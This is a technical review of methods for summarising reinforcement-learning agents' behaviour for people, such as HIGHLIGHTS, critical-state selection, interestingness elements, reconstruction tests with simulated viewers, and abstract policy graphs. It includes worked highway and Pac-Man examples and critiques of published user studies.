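In the highway example, the importance of 2.55 depends on the low value of speeding up into the car ahead, which a competent driver would never do. The gap between the two sensible actions, slowing down and moving over, is only about 1.6. Likewise, when another vehicle is alongside, the car can always steer into it, so an uneventful stretch in heavy traffic can score as high as a hard decision. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and note that it is worst in tasks with many actions. If the other Q-values stay the same, adding an action can raise the importance but never lower it. They suggest using the variance of the Q-values instead, or a measure of regret.

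A large gap also doesn't guarantee that the choice has a visible effect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows viewers the path an agent took next to the path it would have taken after a different action. Choosing states by the difference in Q-values proved unsuitable because the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path in those states that the two paths were almost identical. The main study instead used the value of the last state on a path, which reflects where an action leads after several steps.

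Even when the gap correctly identifies a decisive moment, it may reveal little about the agent's strategy. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looked for important states in small Pac-Man scenarios where the goal was to eat. The highest scores went to states in which Pac-Man was right next to the food, because turning away then would do the most harm. How the agent got there is usually more interesting. The 29 earlier steps in a HIGHLIGHTS clip help show this if they include the relevant decision.

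The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates, which are poor if the agent is badly trained. For example, a car may not have learned that following closely leads to crashes. Its Q-values for slowing down and speeding up behind another vehicle may then be nearly equal, so the state's importance is low and the summary leaves out a weakness that a buyer would want to see. Someone comparing this car with a better one might see the better car in difficult situations and the worse one in trivial situations. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance values of several agents, so that the choice of clips does not depend on the estimates of the agent under review. To compare two agents, a program can instead select states in which they would act differently, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) does.

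### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from a similar intuition. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or drifts slightly, but if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. They call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions to the rest, and they give two ways to find such states.

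One rule uses only the policy's action probabilities. It selects states in which their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below a threshold t:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s) < t

With five actions, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.2 has an entropy of 1.61. If it gives one action 0.96 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy is 0.22. The other rule uses Q-values and compares the best action with the average one:

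max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions. This reduces the influence of a single terrible option. Suppose four of five actions have a Q-value of 10 and the fifth has −10. The HIGHLIGHTS importance is 20, but the difference from the average is only 4. If one action is worth 10 and the other four −10, the importance is still 20, while the difference from the average is 16. Huang and colleagues' rule separates a state in which almost anything works from one in which only one action does. It still gives equal weight to every action, including those the agent never takes.

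The entropy rule works only if the policy strongly prefers one action in critical states and not in others. Ordinary training can produce a policy that strongly prefers one action in every state, and the rule would then mark every state as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this with soft actor-critic, a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which gives the agent an incentive to act randomly where the choice makes little difference. But they found the Q-value rule more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to get the bonus without really varying what it does. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands, a policy can spread its probability over many commands above the cap, all of which turn the wheel by the same amount.

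For a simulated highway car that could only steer, they recorded 10,000 steps and kept the 10% with the highest criticality. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by similarity of activity in the network's last hidden layer, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. This handles near duplicates more directly than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because it doesn't depend on the order in which the states arrived. However, a cluster of 500 states and a cluster of five each contribute one state, so the viewer can't tell which situation is common.

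Huang and colleagues want the viewer to check the policy's priorities as well as its actions. A driving policy has learned the wrong priorities if it treats an empty crosswalk as critical or doesn't treat a red light as critical. In their experiment, two policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640. But the less trained one had at least two critical states that did not look critical to the researchers, and its critical states were simpler on average.

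A missing critical state is harder to notice. If none of the ten clips includes a red light, red lights may not be critical states for the policy, or they may be critical but another clip from the same cluster was selected instead. Huang and colleagues concede that having to generalize from the states shown to those left out is a considerable burden on the viewer.

### Other reasons to show a moment

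High stakes are only one reason to show a clip. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for several others in an agent's history. Their program counts how often the agent visited each state, n(s), how often it took each action there, n(s, a), and which states followed. It also uses the learned Q-values and V(s), the Q-value of the best action in s. From these it derives a set of "interestingness elements":

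| Element | How the program finds it | What a clip might show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Highest and lowest n(s) | Routine play, or places the agent has learned to avoid |
| Certain and uncertain decisions | Low and high evenness of the actions taken in s | A task the agent has mastered, or one that needs more training |
| Minima and maxima | V(s) is no higher, or no lower, than the value of any state seen to follow it | Trouble, or a goal reached |
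| Likely sequences | Likely paths from a minimum to a maximum, with a preference for high-value endings | How the agent gets out of trouble |
| Predictable and unpredictable outcomes | Low and high evenness of the states that follow an action | Steady surroundings, or a gamble |
| Prediction errors | Unusual averages of r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) | A situation that is hard to learn |
| Contradictions | Action values that are out of proportion to immediate rewards | A sacrifice now for a gain later |

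Evenness is entropy on a scale from 0 to 1:

ξ = −Σ p ln p / ln N

where p is each option's share and N is the number of options. If an agent with four possible moves has used each of them 25 times in a state, ξ is 1. If it has used one move 97 times and the others once each, ξ is 0.12. Huang and colleagues would select only the decisive states, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio also select the undecided ones, where the agent may need help.

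They tested the approach on the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. A clip lasted 21 steps, about five seconds, with ten steps on either side of the chosen moment. They faded each clip in and out because viewers sometimes couldn't tell which moment it was meant to show. To keep the clips varied, the program compares all k + 1 candidates whenever a new one arrives and keeps the k clips with the highest value of

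(largest distance between two clips) × (smallest distance between two clips)

If two clips are almost identical, the smallest distance is close to zero and so is the product, so one of the two tends to be dropped. The difference in game score was chosen as the distance so that the clips would cover different stages of play. By this measure, two identical leaps in front of a car count as very different if one comes early in the game and the other late.

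Counting works in their version of Frogger because the agent observes only which of six things lies in each of four directions, so there are at most 1,296 states. The highway agent observes 25 continuous numbers and may never observe the same values twice, so n(s) would be 1 for almost every observed state. A program would have to group similar observations before counting them.

The counts also depend on which episodes go into them. Sequeira and Gervasio combined 2,000 training episodes with 2,000 test episodes to capture difficulties the agent had met while learning, but took clips only from the test episodes. Agents explore at random early in training, so the program may label a state uncertain because of those early actions, even if the trained agent always does the same thing there. Counts from the test episodes alone would better show how the trained agent usually behaves.

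Someone still has to choose which of the many elements to show. In the user study, no single element gave viewers an accurate impression of every agent.

### Ranking whole episodes

A single moment can't show whether the agent eventually succeeds. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, therefore score entire trajectories. They multiply each state's importance by a second factor and take the average over the trajectory τ:

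I(τ) = average over (s, a) in τ of [ΔQ(s) × R(s, a)]

ΔQ(s) is the gap between the best and worst Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS. R(s, a) here measures the agent's commitment to its path, not the reward. Several versions were tested, including how far the chosen action's Q-value lies above the average and how decisive the policy is. The version that worked best, called V-Goal, measures closeness to the goal as |V(s) / V(s_final)|, where s_final is the goal state.

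They tested the score on good and bad episodes collected throughout training. In a simulated moon landing, the five episodes with the highest V-Goal scores had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The top five by ΔQ alone averaged 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit, which suggests that the craft hovered or wandered without landing. In Acrobot, where the agent has to reach a goal quickly, V-Goal's top five took 68.8 steps and ΔQ's took 70, a negligible difference.

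F and colleagues then took the best of the top-ranked episodes and replayed it many times, each time forbidding the agent's original action at one step. In Acrobot, every alternative run was longer. For the episode chosen by ΔQ alone, some alternatives were shorter. This comparison answers a contrastive question, but only for one episode, which F and colleagues had selected for its good outcome.

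The top-ranked trajectories may well represent the agent's optimal strategy, as F and colleagues say, but they don't represent what the agent usually does. Sorting episodes by return would be a simpler way to find the most successful ones and would need no Q-values, but the published comparison doesn't include it. Averaging importance can also give a low rank to an episode that contains the moment a viewer most needs to see. If we ignore the second factor, an episode of 100 steps with one near-disaster of importance 20 and 99 steps of importance 1 scores 1.19, less than an uneventful episode with an importance of 2 throughout. F and colleagues also acknowledge that a fully trained agent's episodes are nearly identical in quality, which leaves little to rank.

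### Agents without Q-values

Many agents learn a policy without learning a Q-value for each action. F and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, which ordinarily estimates only a value for each state. They had to fill in a table of Q-values from the agent's value network and divide continuous states into discrete cells. Huang and colleagues mention that one could instead try each action for one step in the simulator and use the value of the resulting state. This requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

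Other researchers replace the Q-values with action probabilities. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) relies on entropy for this reason. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state's riskiness as the gap between the best and worst Q-values, but its agents had none, so it substitutes

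2 × (highest action probability − second-highest action probability) − 1

The substitute is a different quantity from the gap in Q-values. It measures how firmly the policy prefers one action, which indicates little about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a car can safely move to either side of a stopped truck, and the policy gives each side a probability of 0.5 and driving straight on a probability of 0. The gap in Q-values would be large, because driving straight on would cause a crash, but the substitute gives −1, its lowest possible value. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) turned the approach into a toolkit for a wide range of deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but sharing an interface does not make the substitutes equivalent.

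### Rare dangers and frequent habits

Selecting episodes by importance distorts how often events appear to happen. Suppose a Pac-Man agent narrowly escapes a ghost in one game out of ten. In 50 games there will be about five escapes, and if these are the most important states in those games, they could fill every place in a HIGHLIGHTS summary. In 5,000 games, events that occur once in a thousand games could fill it instead. Running more games can therefore make the summary more extreme, which would not happen with a random selection.

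The viewer's expectations matter too. A clip of a car braking for a stopped truck may score high on every measure of importance but teach nothing to a viewer who already expected the car to brake. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticizes selection by entropy or Q-values for ignoring what people already believe, and uses a model of those beliefs to choose examples. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) adopts a related approach, scoring a set of clips by how well a program can infer the policy from it.

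For a recurring behaviour with low stakes, random selection may do better than any of the importance scores. The music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* on 10% of queries has millions of songs available. For almost any query, at least one of them would be a terrible answer, so the gap between best and worst is wide everywhere and does not help select the queries where the song came up. Twenty random queries have an 88% chance of including it, and in 50 a listener would hear it about five times.

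## Testing whether a selection represents the policy

A summary of a policy can convey how often something happens without conveying when, or the reverse. For example, a listener who hears *The Final Countdown* five times in 50 random queries can roughly estimate how often the recommender plays it, but may not know which queries lead to it and so can't predict the response to the next one.

A summary can represent a policy in three senses. It can cover the kinds of situation the agent meets, show how often things happen, or let a viewer predict the agent's actions in states it leaves out. Suppose a highway car has only open road in 90% of its episodes, comes up behind a slow vehicle in 9%, and meets a stopped truck in 1%. One clip of each covers all three situations, but a viewer might conclude that stopped trucks are common. Five random episodes show the proportions better on average, but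 usually leave out the truck. Two clips of slow vehicles might show the car overtaking when the gap in the next lane is 20 metres and staying behind when it is 10. From these, a viewer can guess what the car does at 30 metres or at 5, but can't learn what it does when it meets a stopped truck or how often it has to choose whether to overtake.

Coverage also depends on which kinds someone chose to list. If the list has a single entry for slow vehicles, a summary can cover that entry without showing that the car treats motorcycles differently. For written summaries, *From Actions to Words* uses experts' observations as the list and measures how many of them the text contains.

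### How much a few random episodes reveal

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance that none of n random episodes contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A behaviour present in 10% of episodes therefore has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 probability of not appearing in any of five clips from separate episodes.

| Share of episodes with the behaviour | Chance that 5 miss it | Chance that 50 miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
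|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.95 | 2,995 |

These figures are correct only if every clip from a game containing the behaviour shows it. If each clip covers only a fifth of a game and the behaviour happens briefly at a random point, a behaviour that occurs in 10% of games appears in about 2% of clips, so five clips are even more likely to miss it.

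The same formula gives an upper bound on the crash rate when a viewer has seen no crashes. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 50 random episodes without a crash, the 95% upper bound is about 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 crash-free episodes. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no crashes would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation is poor for five episodes, where it gives 60% and the exact bound is 45%, so five clips without a crash are still compatible with a car that crashes in two runs out of five.

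Seeing a behaviour once in a few episodes is weak evidence of how often the policy produces it. If one of five random episodes contains a crash, the exact 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 0.5% to 72%.

Selecting clips by importance finds rare events much faster, but viewers can't calculate any such bound from the clips because they don't show how many episodes the program searched.

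### Inferring the policy from a summary

Frequencies can be counted, but prediction needs a viewer. A reconstruction test replaces the viewer with a program that infers the whole policy from the summary, and then checks the inference in states the summary left out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, turned the test into a recipe for making summaries:

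choose T, with |T| = k, to maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)

T is a set of k state-action pairs, M is a model of how the viewer generalizes, π̂(T, M) is the policy that viewer would infer from T, and π\* is the agent's real policy. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for instance by the share of states left out of T in which they pick the same action. The choice of M matters because a set of examples that is ideal for one viewer can be almost useless to another.

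### A viewer who infers the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, assumed that people do something like this when they watch a car. (Huang also led the later work on critical states.) The reward is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to other cars, acceleration and turning, and the viewer's task is to work out the weights θ. The viewer starts with a belief P(θ) and updates it after each trajectory ξ:

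P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

A program then picks the traffic scenes in which the car's driving gives the highest probability to the true weights, θ\*.

A few scenes can be enough to represent a policy. In an invented example, a car gains reward for speed and loses it for closeness to other cars. In one scene, merging ahead of another car instead of behind it adds 2 units of speed and 1 of closeness. The car merges ahead, so the penalty for a unit of closeness is at most the reward for 2 units of speed. In another scene, merging ahead adds only 1 unit of speed for 1 of closeness. The car merges behind, so the penalty is at least the reward for 1 unit of speed. A viewer who has seen both scenes can predict that the car will merge ahead if it gains 3 units of speed per unit of closeness and behind if it gains 0.5, but cannot predict what it will do at 1.5. A hundred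 clips of an empty road would add nothing, since almost any weighting of speed and closeness would produce the same driving there.

A perfect viewer would rule out every θ for which the observed trajectory is not exactly optimal. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, one scene was enough for such a viewer to eliminate all the wrong candidates. People can't spot tiny departures from the optimum, so they also built summaries for five models of less exact viewers. The most successful model assumes that a viewer keeps a candidate θ as long as its best trajectory stays physically close to the observed one.

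An online study tested the summaries with 161 people, after excluding 30 who failed an attention check. Participants watched the selected scenes and then, in each of six new scenes, picked which of four trajectories matched the car's style. Each answer's score was the participant's confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong. Summaries for the best inexact viewer led to higher scores than the single scene for the perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher scores than eight randomly chosen scenes, which a separate group watched (p = 0.23).

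The number of scenes had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). The mix of strategies seemed to matter much more. Participants who had seen the car merge ahead, but never behind, did worse on scenes where it merged behind than participants who had seen neither. They apparently concluded that the car always merged ahead. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term for coverage to the objective:

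P(θ\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ × (number of different strategies shown)

where λ is zero until further scenes stop improving the first term. The new summaries did beat random scenes (p = 0.049), while random scenes with one example per strategy did not (p = 0.159). This is thin evidence for the combined method, since the p-value only just passes the usual threshold and, as the authors acknowledge, they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The damage done by one-sided examples is the more useful finding, because a summary chosen by importance can easily contain five escapes to the left and none to the right.

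The approach is also limited in explaining unwanted behaviour. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the true reward has to be among the candidates the viewer considers. The method also assumes that the car drives optimally for that reward, which a trained network often doesn't do. If a car tailgates because it never learned that following closely leads to crashes, a viewer who had inferred its reward perfectly would still expect it to keep its distance.

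### A viewer who copies similar states

People might simply expect the agent to do what it did last time in a similar state, without thinking about its goals. A program that predicts actions this way is doing imitation learning. Lage and colleagues modelled this viewer's guesses with a network that links similar states. The actions in the summary spread along the links, so the guess for a state left out of the summary is an average of the guesses for its neighbours, weighted by similarity. If such a state has only two neighbours, both in the summary, and its similarity is 0.8 to one where the car slowed down and 0.2 to one where it moved left, the viewer expects the car to slow down.

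The summary for this viewer grows one pair at a time. At each step, the program adds the state-action pair that minimizes the number of remaining mistakes:

Σ 1[π̂⁺(s′) ≠ a′]

The sum runs over the states still left out, a′ is the agent's real action in s′, and π̂⁺ is the policy the viewer would infer with the new pair included. The objective does not use reward, so it can handle an agent that makes systematic errors. Its weakness is unfamiliar situations because, as Milani and colleagues note, a policy learned by imitation is based only on the states and actions in its examples and may not generalize beyond them.

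For comparison, Lage and colleagues also built summaries for a viewer who infers the reward. They used an existing algorithm, SCOT, which treats every choice the agent makes as a constraint on the reward weights w:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

μ(s, a) gives the expected amount of each feature the agent collects after taking action a in state s, and a′ is any action it could have taken instead. The two merging scenes above each impose one such constraint. SCOT searches for a small set of trajectories that together impose all the constraints the full policy does.

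### The cost of a mismatch

Lage and colleagues tested each kind of summary with each kind of reader in three domains. The first was a 9 × 9 grid with five types of tile, worth between −100 and 100. The second was a small Pac-Man board with one ghost and a single pellet walled in on three sides. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six biomarkers and switches each of two drugs on or off. Summaries held 24 states in the grid and the HIV simulator and 12 in Pac-Man. They measured how often the reader predicted the right action in states left out of the summary, and how much the inferred policy's return differed from the original's. They averaged the results over 75 random restarts.

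When each reader had a summary made for it, the copying reader was more accurate in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, while the reward-inferring reader was more accurate in the grid. Readers generally reconstructed the policy best from the summaries made for them, but in Pac-Man the reward-inferring reader did about as well with the summary made for the copying reader.

The published accuracies for the particular summaries that the researchers later showed to people give an idea of the cost:

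| Domain | Reader | Summary made for copying | Summary made for inferring the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | Copies similar states | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| HIV simulator | Infers the reward | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Grid | Copies similar states | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Grid | Infers the reward | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Guessing would give 0.25 in the HIV simulator and 0.20 in the grid, so a mismatched summary in the grid was almost no help. Because Lage and colleagues picked these summaries for showing the expected pattern, the table illustrates how large the loss can be but does not estimate its usual size.

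In the HIV simulator, the copying reader predicted few actions correctly from one kind of mismatched summary, yet its inferred policy earned nearly the same return as the original. Similarity of return is therefore a poor test of whether a summary conveys behaviour.

### Which viewer people resemble

In the fuller version of the paper, Lage and colleagues showed each of 147 people one of the summaries and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine other states. They disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers to stop participants from relying on medical knowledge. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions.

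In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like copying ("I chose based on the similarity of the blood tests levels"), and only one described working out what the treatment was for. Participants with the copying summary got 45% of the actions right, compared with 33% for those with the other summary (p < 0.001). The format of the summaries may explain part of the gap. The copying summary had twelve separate states, while the other had four runs of three consecutive states. The states within each run probably resembled one another, so that summary offered less variety.

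In the grid, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made almost no difference (38% and 37%). Participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. That comparison involves only 31 people, and they chose their own approach. Those who paid closer attention may have been more likely both to notice the goal and to answer correctly.

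So there is no single model of the viewer to build summaries for. People also did much worse than the programs, which, when given a matching summary, got 67–78% of the same nine questions right in the HIV task and 78–100% in the grid. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that only tile colours mattered to it. A reconstruction test can show that a summary contains the information, but people may look at different features and miss it.

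### What one score leaves out

Recent papers often report a figure called fidelity. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the percentage of states in which a simplified policy and the original choose the same action, and the same calculation can score a policy inferred from a summary. The result depends on which states are counted. If 95% of recorded states are open road, where the car keeps its speed, a reconstruction that always keeps its speed scores 95% even though it never brakes for a truck. Lage and colleagues counted each distinct state once in the grid and in Pac-Man, which stops common states from dominating but gives a state the agent hardly ever enters as much weight as one it enters constantly. For the human study, they chose test states in which the agent's actions were evenly spread, so participants could succeed without any sense of how often the agent took each action.

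Fidelity can also refer to the variety of the selected episodes' returns rather than to prediction. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it from how far those returns lie from their average, with more weight on longer episodes. Episodes from random starts had a fidelity of about 1.5 for a robot arm after 100,000 training steps, but 0.17 after 150,000, when the arm had become reliable. A set of clips that accurately shows an arm succeeding every time would score close to zero. Because this fidelity measures variety, it shouldn't be compared with accuracy in left-out states.

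Predicting every action may also be the wrong goal. Menkes, Hallak and Amir argue in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* that a driver deciding when to take over from a car doesn't need to know that it sometimes changes lanes pointlessly on an open road, however common that is. Even so, the score they tested with people was a reconstruction score. They trained a classifier on the states and actions in five highway episodes and measured

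average over held-out (s, a) of log P(a | s)

where P(a | s) is the probability the classifier gives to the agent's real action. A probability of 0.8 contributes −0.22 and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.30, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Since there are far too many sets of five to try them all, a genetic algorithm bred good sets from parts of other good sets.

The car in the user study had a defect. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only braked. Participants who had watched a high-scoring summary were better at picking the scenario in which to take over than those who had watched a low-scoring one (160 people, p = 0.02). This is encouraging because it suggests that a score computed by a program can identify summaries that help people. But a deliberately poor summary is easy to beat, and a comparison with random episodes or clips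 chosen by importance would have been more informative.

### Stating frequencies and changing the conditions

The simplest remedy for distorted frequencies is to state the true ones. A program can count events in thousands of recordings, so the viewer doesn't have to estimate a rate from clips. A caption might read "near-collisions in 6 of 500 random episodes", which implies a true rate between roughly 0.4% and 2.6%. But someone first has to define a near-collision precisely enough for a program to recognize it, which raises the same difficulties as defining a behaviour measure.

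The most direct evidence that such numbers help comes from a language model, not from people. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, had a model read records of a simple controller's runs and revise the controller. Each controller ran 20 times, and in one version the model read the best, worst and median runs. On a pole-balancing task, 304 of its 1,000 revisions made the controller worse, and in 233 of those the model cited a worst run that was below the median in its reasoning. In one case from a version of Pong, the best run scored 3, the worst 2 and the median 3. The average over all 20 was 2.95, consistent with only one run scoring below 3. The model changed six parameters to fix the problem, and the average fell to 0.15.

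Abu Hara and colleagues then kept the median run but replaced the best and worst runs with totals for all 20, including the number of successes. Harmful revisions fell from 30.4% to 13.7% on pole-balancing and from 32.3% to 12.4% on Pong. The new version also told the model to leave good controllers largely alone, so the drop can't be attributed to the totals alone. People may make a similar mistake. In a pilot by Menkes and colleagues, participants who had seen collisions in a summary tended to match it with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the car's speed and lane changes. The pilot did not include a summary that gave the number of collisions.

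Another remedy is to put a few random episodes next to the clips chosen for importance, and to label both. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Five random episodes would probably show viewers what ordinary driving looks like, which should correct the impression that every drive includes a narrow escape. But five are too few to show how rare narrow escapes are, so the caption would still need to state how often they happen.

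Neither remedy helps if the agent will face conditions that the recordings don't contain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) argues that clips from the training environment often reveal little about what an agent does in new conditions. It proposes using a separate exploring policy to move the agent from familiar states to more varied ones, then showing runs that begin there. Because the exploring policy reaches each starting point by acting in the environment, viewers see only situations that could arise.

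Altmann and colleagues instead search for informative starting positions. Their program changes the agent's initial position over 40 rounds and favours runs that cover new ground or differ from the others in how decisive the policy is. They applied it to an agent that had learned to cross a small grid from one fixed position. Showing only runs from that position would have suggested that the agent was competent. From some other positions it stood still, and random starting positions did not always uncover this. Like selection by importance, the search can find a failure but cannot establish how much it matters. That depends on how often the agent will start from such a position in use, which can be estimated only with data from that use.

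## Graphs, clusters and rules drawn from recorded episodes

Some researchers condense many recorded episodes into one model of the policy, which may be a graph of typical situations, a set of clusters or a list of if-then rules. They do this to show what usually leads to what, for instance whether the car tends to wait behind a slow vehicle before it overtakes. Clips of single events don't show this, even with captions stating how often each event happens. Researchers don't have to specify a behaviour measure in advance, so the model may reveal a pattern they hadn't thought to look for. But a clustering program returns clusters even when the recordings contain no distinct patterns.

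### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow carries the probability of passing from one group to another. To build the graph, a program needs the policy, a set of recorded transitions (a state, the action taken and the next state) and a value function V(s), which estimates the return expected from state s. The method assumes that the policy always takes the same action in a given state. It also assumes that a list of yes-or-no features describes each state. The program then does the following:

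1. It discards every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently, because the recordings may date from earlier in training.
2. It sorts the rest into groups by action.
3. Within each group, it calculates the importance of each feature f:

   I_f = (average V where f is 0 − average V where f is 1) × √(p₀ × p₁)

   where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in which f is 0 and 1.
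4. It finds the feature with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, splits that group in two along the feature, and repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
5. For each final group, it calculates the share of transitions that lead to each of the others.

Because every split follows a feature, each node has an exact description, and people can understand it without watching clips. In one of Topin and Veloso's graphs, for example, a node contains all the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and the agent always makes item 1 there.

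A graph for the highway car might have three nodes. The numbers here are invented:

| Node and action | Transitions recorded | Next in A | Next in B | Next in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open road, keep speed | 1,000 | 900 (0.90) | 50 (0.05) | 50 (0.05) |
| B: slow vehicle ahead, left lane free, move left | 125 | 100 (0.80) | 0 (0.00) | 25 (0.20) |
| C: slow vehicle ahead, left lane full, slow down | 250 | 0 (0.00) | 75 (0.30) | 175 (0.70) |

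The table shows how common each situation is and how the situations follow one another. The car spends 73% of its steps on open road and 18% waiting behind someone. After waiting, it always overtakes before returning to open road. The chance that a waiting car is on open road two steps later is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Recordings from training can distort these shares, as they can Sequeira and Gervasio's counts. Step 1 removes actions that the current policy wouldn't take, but keeps situations that the car now avoids.

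### What the groups and arrows leave out

The two-step calculation relies on a Markov assumption: the next node depends only on the current node, not on how the car got there or which of the node's states it is in. Suppose that half the recorded moments in node C come from light traffic, where the left lane opens up with probability 0.6 at each step. The other half come from jams, where the lane stays full for at least five more steps. The average probability of the lane opening is 0.3, as in the table. The graph then gives a probability of 0.7⁵ = 0.17 that a waiting car will still be waiting after five steps. The true figure for a random moment in C is 0.5 × 0.4⁵ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51. Relying on the graph would therefore mean greatly underestimating how often the car gets stuck, which is the kind of recurring behaviour the graph ought to reveal. Measuring the waits in the recordings would expose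 the error.

Grouping states can hide rare dangers. Suppose a stopped truck is present in 1% of a group's states and lowers their value by 5. Its importance is 5 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.5. Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 in their experiments, so the program would keep states with the truck in the same group as states with ordinary traffic. They interpret importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches, but the square root is never more than 0.5. A feature must therefore change the value by at least 2 to reach a threshold of 1, and by more unless it is present in exactly half the states.

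Using V to test similarity is also a compromise. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values lead to similar outcomes, so the agent probably treats them alike. However, a car that moves left and stays there may have the same expected return as one that moves left and comes straight back. Topin and Veloso note that the method would work with other measures, but V is readily available for most trained agents.

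The method was tested on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task in which some items serve as parts for others. With 15 items, there are 32,768 possible states. The program correctly judged whether a feature mattered in a state more than 93% of the time when given 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time when given 80%. Its predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when making an item always used up its parts. When parts were used up at random, accuracy fell steadily, but not sharply, with the number of steps. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states doubled with each new item.

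These are proper tests of generalization, but the task's yes-or-no features and fixed dependencies suit the method unusually well. Applying the method to the highway agent would first require turning its continuous observations into yes-or-no features. Topin and Veloso were still running a user study when they published.

### Easier graphs, landmarks and machines with memory

Later researchers changed what the nodes represent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes *CAPS* (McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) as an attempt to make abstract policy graphs more comprehensible. Landmark-based summaries, such as TLdR, instead pick out conditions the agent satisfies on its way to the goal. For a delivery robot, these might be holding the parcel and reaching the right floor. A list of landmarks is short, but it leaves out what the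 robot does between them.

Another approach suits agents whose networks carry a memory from step to step. It restricts the memory to a small number of discrete values and extracts a finite-state machine, a diagram of internal states and the inputs that move the agent between them. Such a machine could distinguish a car that has just started overtaking from one that is about to finish, even if both observe the same traffic. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) mention this work with approval but are more critical of summaries built from abstract states or landmarks, which typically have no formal way of checking how closely they match the agent's decisions or whether they apply to new situations.

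### Clusters learned from sequences

A person supplies the features in an Abstract Policy Graph. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) try to learn the categories from the recordings instead. They were responding to *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which attributes an agent's decision to particular trajectories in its training data. Rishav and colleagues object that one trajectory often contains several behaviours. If a decision to brake is traced to a 40-second drive with two lane changes, a near-collision and a long stretch of open road, the user still doesn't know which part is relevant.

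The method begins with a network that reads up to 50 or 60 consecutive states and actions. At each step, it produces a vector, a list of numbers that describes the sequence so far. The network then replaces this vector with the nearest code, which is one of the vectors in a learned codebook. A second network uses the chosen codes to predict the states that follow. Training reduces both the prediction error and the distance between the original vectors and their codes. Each moment in a recording gets one of a limited number of codes, and moments with the same code should tend to have similar continuations.

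**A graph over the codes.** One behaviour can still end up with several codes, because small differences in the preceding steps change the vector. Rishav and colleagues therefore connect the codes in a graph with the weights

w_ij = Count(c_i → c_j) + λ × ‖c_i − c_j‖²

where the count is the normalized frequency with which code j follows code i, and the last term is the squared distance between the two codes. The similarity of two codes is the sum of the weights in both directions, w_ij + w_ji.

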